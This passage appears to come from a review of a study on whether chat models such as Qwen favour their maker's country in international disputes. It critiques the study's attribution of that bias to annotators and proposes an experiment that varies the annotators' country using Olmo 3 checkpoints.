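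The pattern is also more about attitudes to China than loyalty to the maker's country. The French model Mistral scored −1.46 on favouring France in English and +0.45 in French. Bladon and Bent present this difference as a sign that the maker's language brings out a national preference, but in their table Google's Gemma scored higher in French, at +0.57. Mistral's figures are also uncertain because, in English, its chat version gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

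Qwen is therefore the only clear case of a chat model that favours its maker's country. Its preference appeared across topics, ranging from +0.54 in disputes over technology exports to +4.95 in those over sovereignty. It averaged about the same on politically charged topics (+3.10) as on more routine ones such as trade and airspace (+3.09). It was much stronger in disputes with Japan (+4.39) or the US (+4.34) than with Indonesia (+0.78). Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the score on the first question from 3.09 to 1.37.

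However, the preference nearly disappeared when Qwen had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before its answer. In 60 such answers, it chose China about as often as the other country, though the probabilities behind those choices still leaned towards China by 0.84. A user who asks for an opinion with reasons would probably see much less bias than the headline figure suggests.

#### Countries that do not exist

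Qwen might favour China because it has learned facts or opinions about China's conduct. To test this, the researchers replaced the real countries with eight invented ones. Four had names that suggest a language: Zhaodong (Chinese), Bretherland (English), Al-Nuriyah (Arabic) and Korvachev (Slavic). The other four names, such as Terluna, were not meant to suggest any language.

Qwen rated Zhaodong most favourably (+0.88) and Bretherland least favourably (−1.03). Mistral rated Bretherland most favourably and Zhaodong well below neutral. Neither model could have had information about these countries' foreign policy, so a Chinese-sounding or English-sounding name was enough to shift the answer.

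This part of the study is relevant to annotation because a model that labels posts might react to a writer's name in the same way. It does not show where the reaction came from. A model could learn to associate Chinese-sounding names with being in the right from worked examples, annotators' choices or its pretraining text.

### Whether it is "the humans, not the data"

The title makes two claims, and the experiment establishes neither. "The humans" suggests people who gave feedback, but Bladon and Bent have no information about who annotated for any of the seven companies, where those people lived or what they chose. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of worked examples, human feedback, safety training and data selection. Worked examples are also data, so if Qwen's preference came from thousands of sample answers in the style of Chinese state media, the cause would still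 be data, only from a later stage of training.

Company policy is another possible cause. A Chinese company might tell annotators to reject answers that criticise the government, or train the model to avoid them. The annotators would then be following a rule, so replacing them with Brazilians who followed the same rule would change little. Bladon and Bent point out that training for some other purpose, such as politeness or caution, could also shift the model's attitudes to countries as a side effect.

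The other half of the title depends on the base models being neutral. A score near zero can mean that a model has no preference, or that the test doesn't reveal the one it has. Qwen's base version put almost all its probability on the two permitted answers, but it could have done so without judging the disputes. In that case, its answers would average out to neutral whatever associations it had learned.

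The existing results, before averaging, could help settle this by showing whether a base model consistently favors one role, such as the country whose aircraft was shot down. If it does, its answers depend on the events described, and its neutrality between countries is informative. If its answers are the same regardless of which country does what, the neutral score is uninformative.

A stronger check would be to train each base model briefly on a few hundred multiple-choice questions about arithmetic or grammar that mention no countries. This would teach the model to answer such questions without teaching it whom to favour. If Qwen then started to favour China, the preference must have been in the base model already. This might happen, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preferences still had different values, which they inherited from their base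 models.

The study shows that a model trained on Chinese text does not automatically favor China. Post-training strongly affects how Qwen answers this kind of question, but it is unknown how much its annotators contributed to that effect.

### Saving a copy after every stage

Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. This would show when a preference appears, but finding out whose preference it is would require varying the annotators' countries while keeping everything else the same.

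A researcher could start with one base model and one set of worked examples, then split the training in two. Both halves would use the same pairs of answers and the same instructions, but one would learn from the choices of annotators in China and the other from the choices of annotators in the US. Here are invented scores for favouring China:

| | Annotators in China | Annotators in the US |
|---|---|---|
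| Base model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After worked examples | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After preference labels | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Half of the final 2.9 comes from the worked examples. Training on American annotators' choices adds another 0.6, which must come from something both groups share, such as the instructions or the answers they chose between. The remaining 0.8 comes from the annotators' country or from something else that differs between the two groups, such as age. A researcher who compared only the base model with the finished one would have attributed all 2.9 to the annotators in China. The same design would work for "delve" or for the gap between American and Indian English, and a similar study could vary who writes the worked examples.

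No public model yet lets researchers isolate how annotators' countries affect the changes between a base model and its chat version. Olmo 3, an open family of models, comes close. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 of its checkpoints, including copies saved after training on worked examples, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. But Olmo 3's preference pairs come from an automated method called Delta Learning and from the judgements of GPT models, so they involve no human annotators whose country could matter.

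The missing data is available in Community Alignment, which includes Indian and American annotators' choices on shared prompts. A researcher could start with the version of Olmo 3 fine-tuned only on worked examples, then train one copy on the Indian choices and another on the American ones. Nigeria is not among the dataset's five countries, so this would not test Hern's claim directly, but it would show whether annotators from two countries can lead the same model to use different words or express different opinions.

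An open model may also lack the habit that researchers want to explain. *Not X, but When* (2026) tried to trace a construction that commercial chatbots overuse in Mandarin. The commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints, which came from different stages of training, used it less than 0.5 times, so there was hardly any overuse to trace. If "delve" or a preference for China is equally rare in Olmo, only the companies that built the affected models can find the stage responsible, and only they know who their annotators were.
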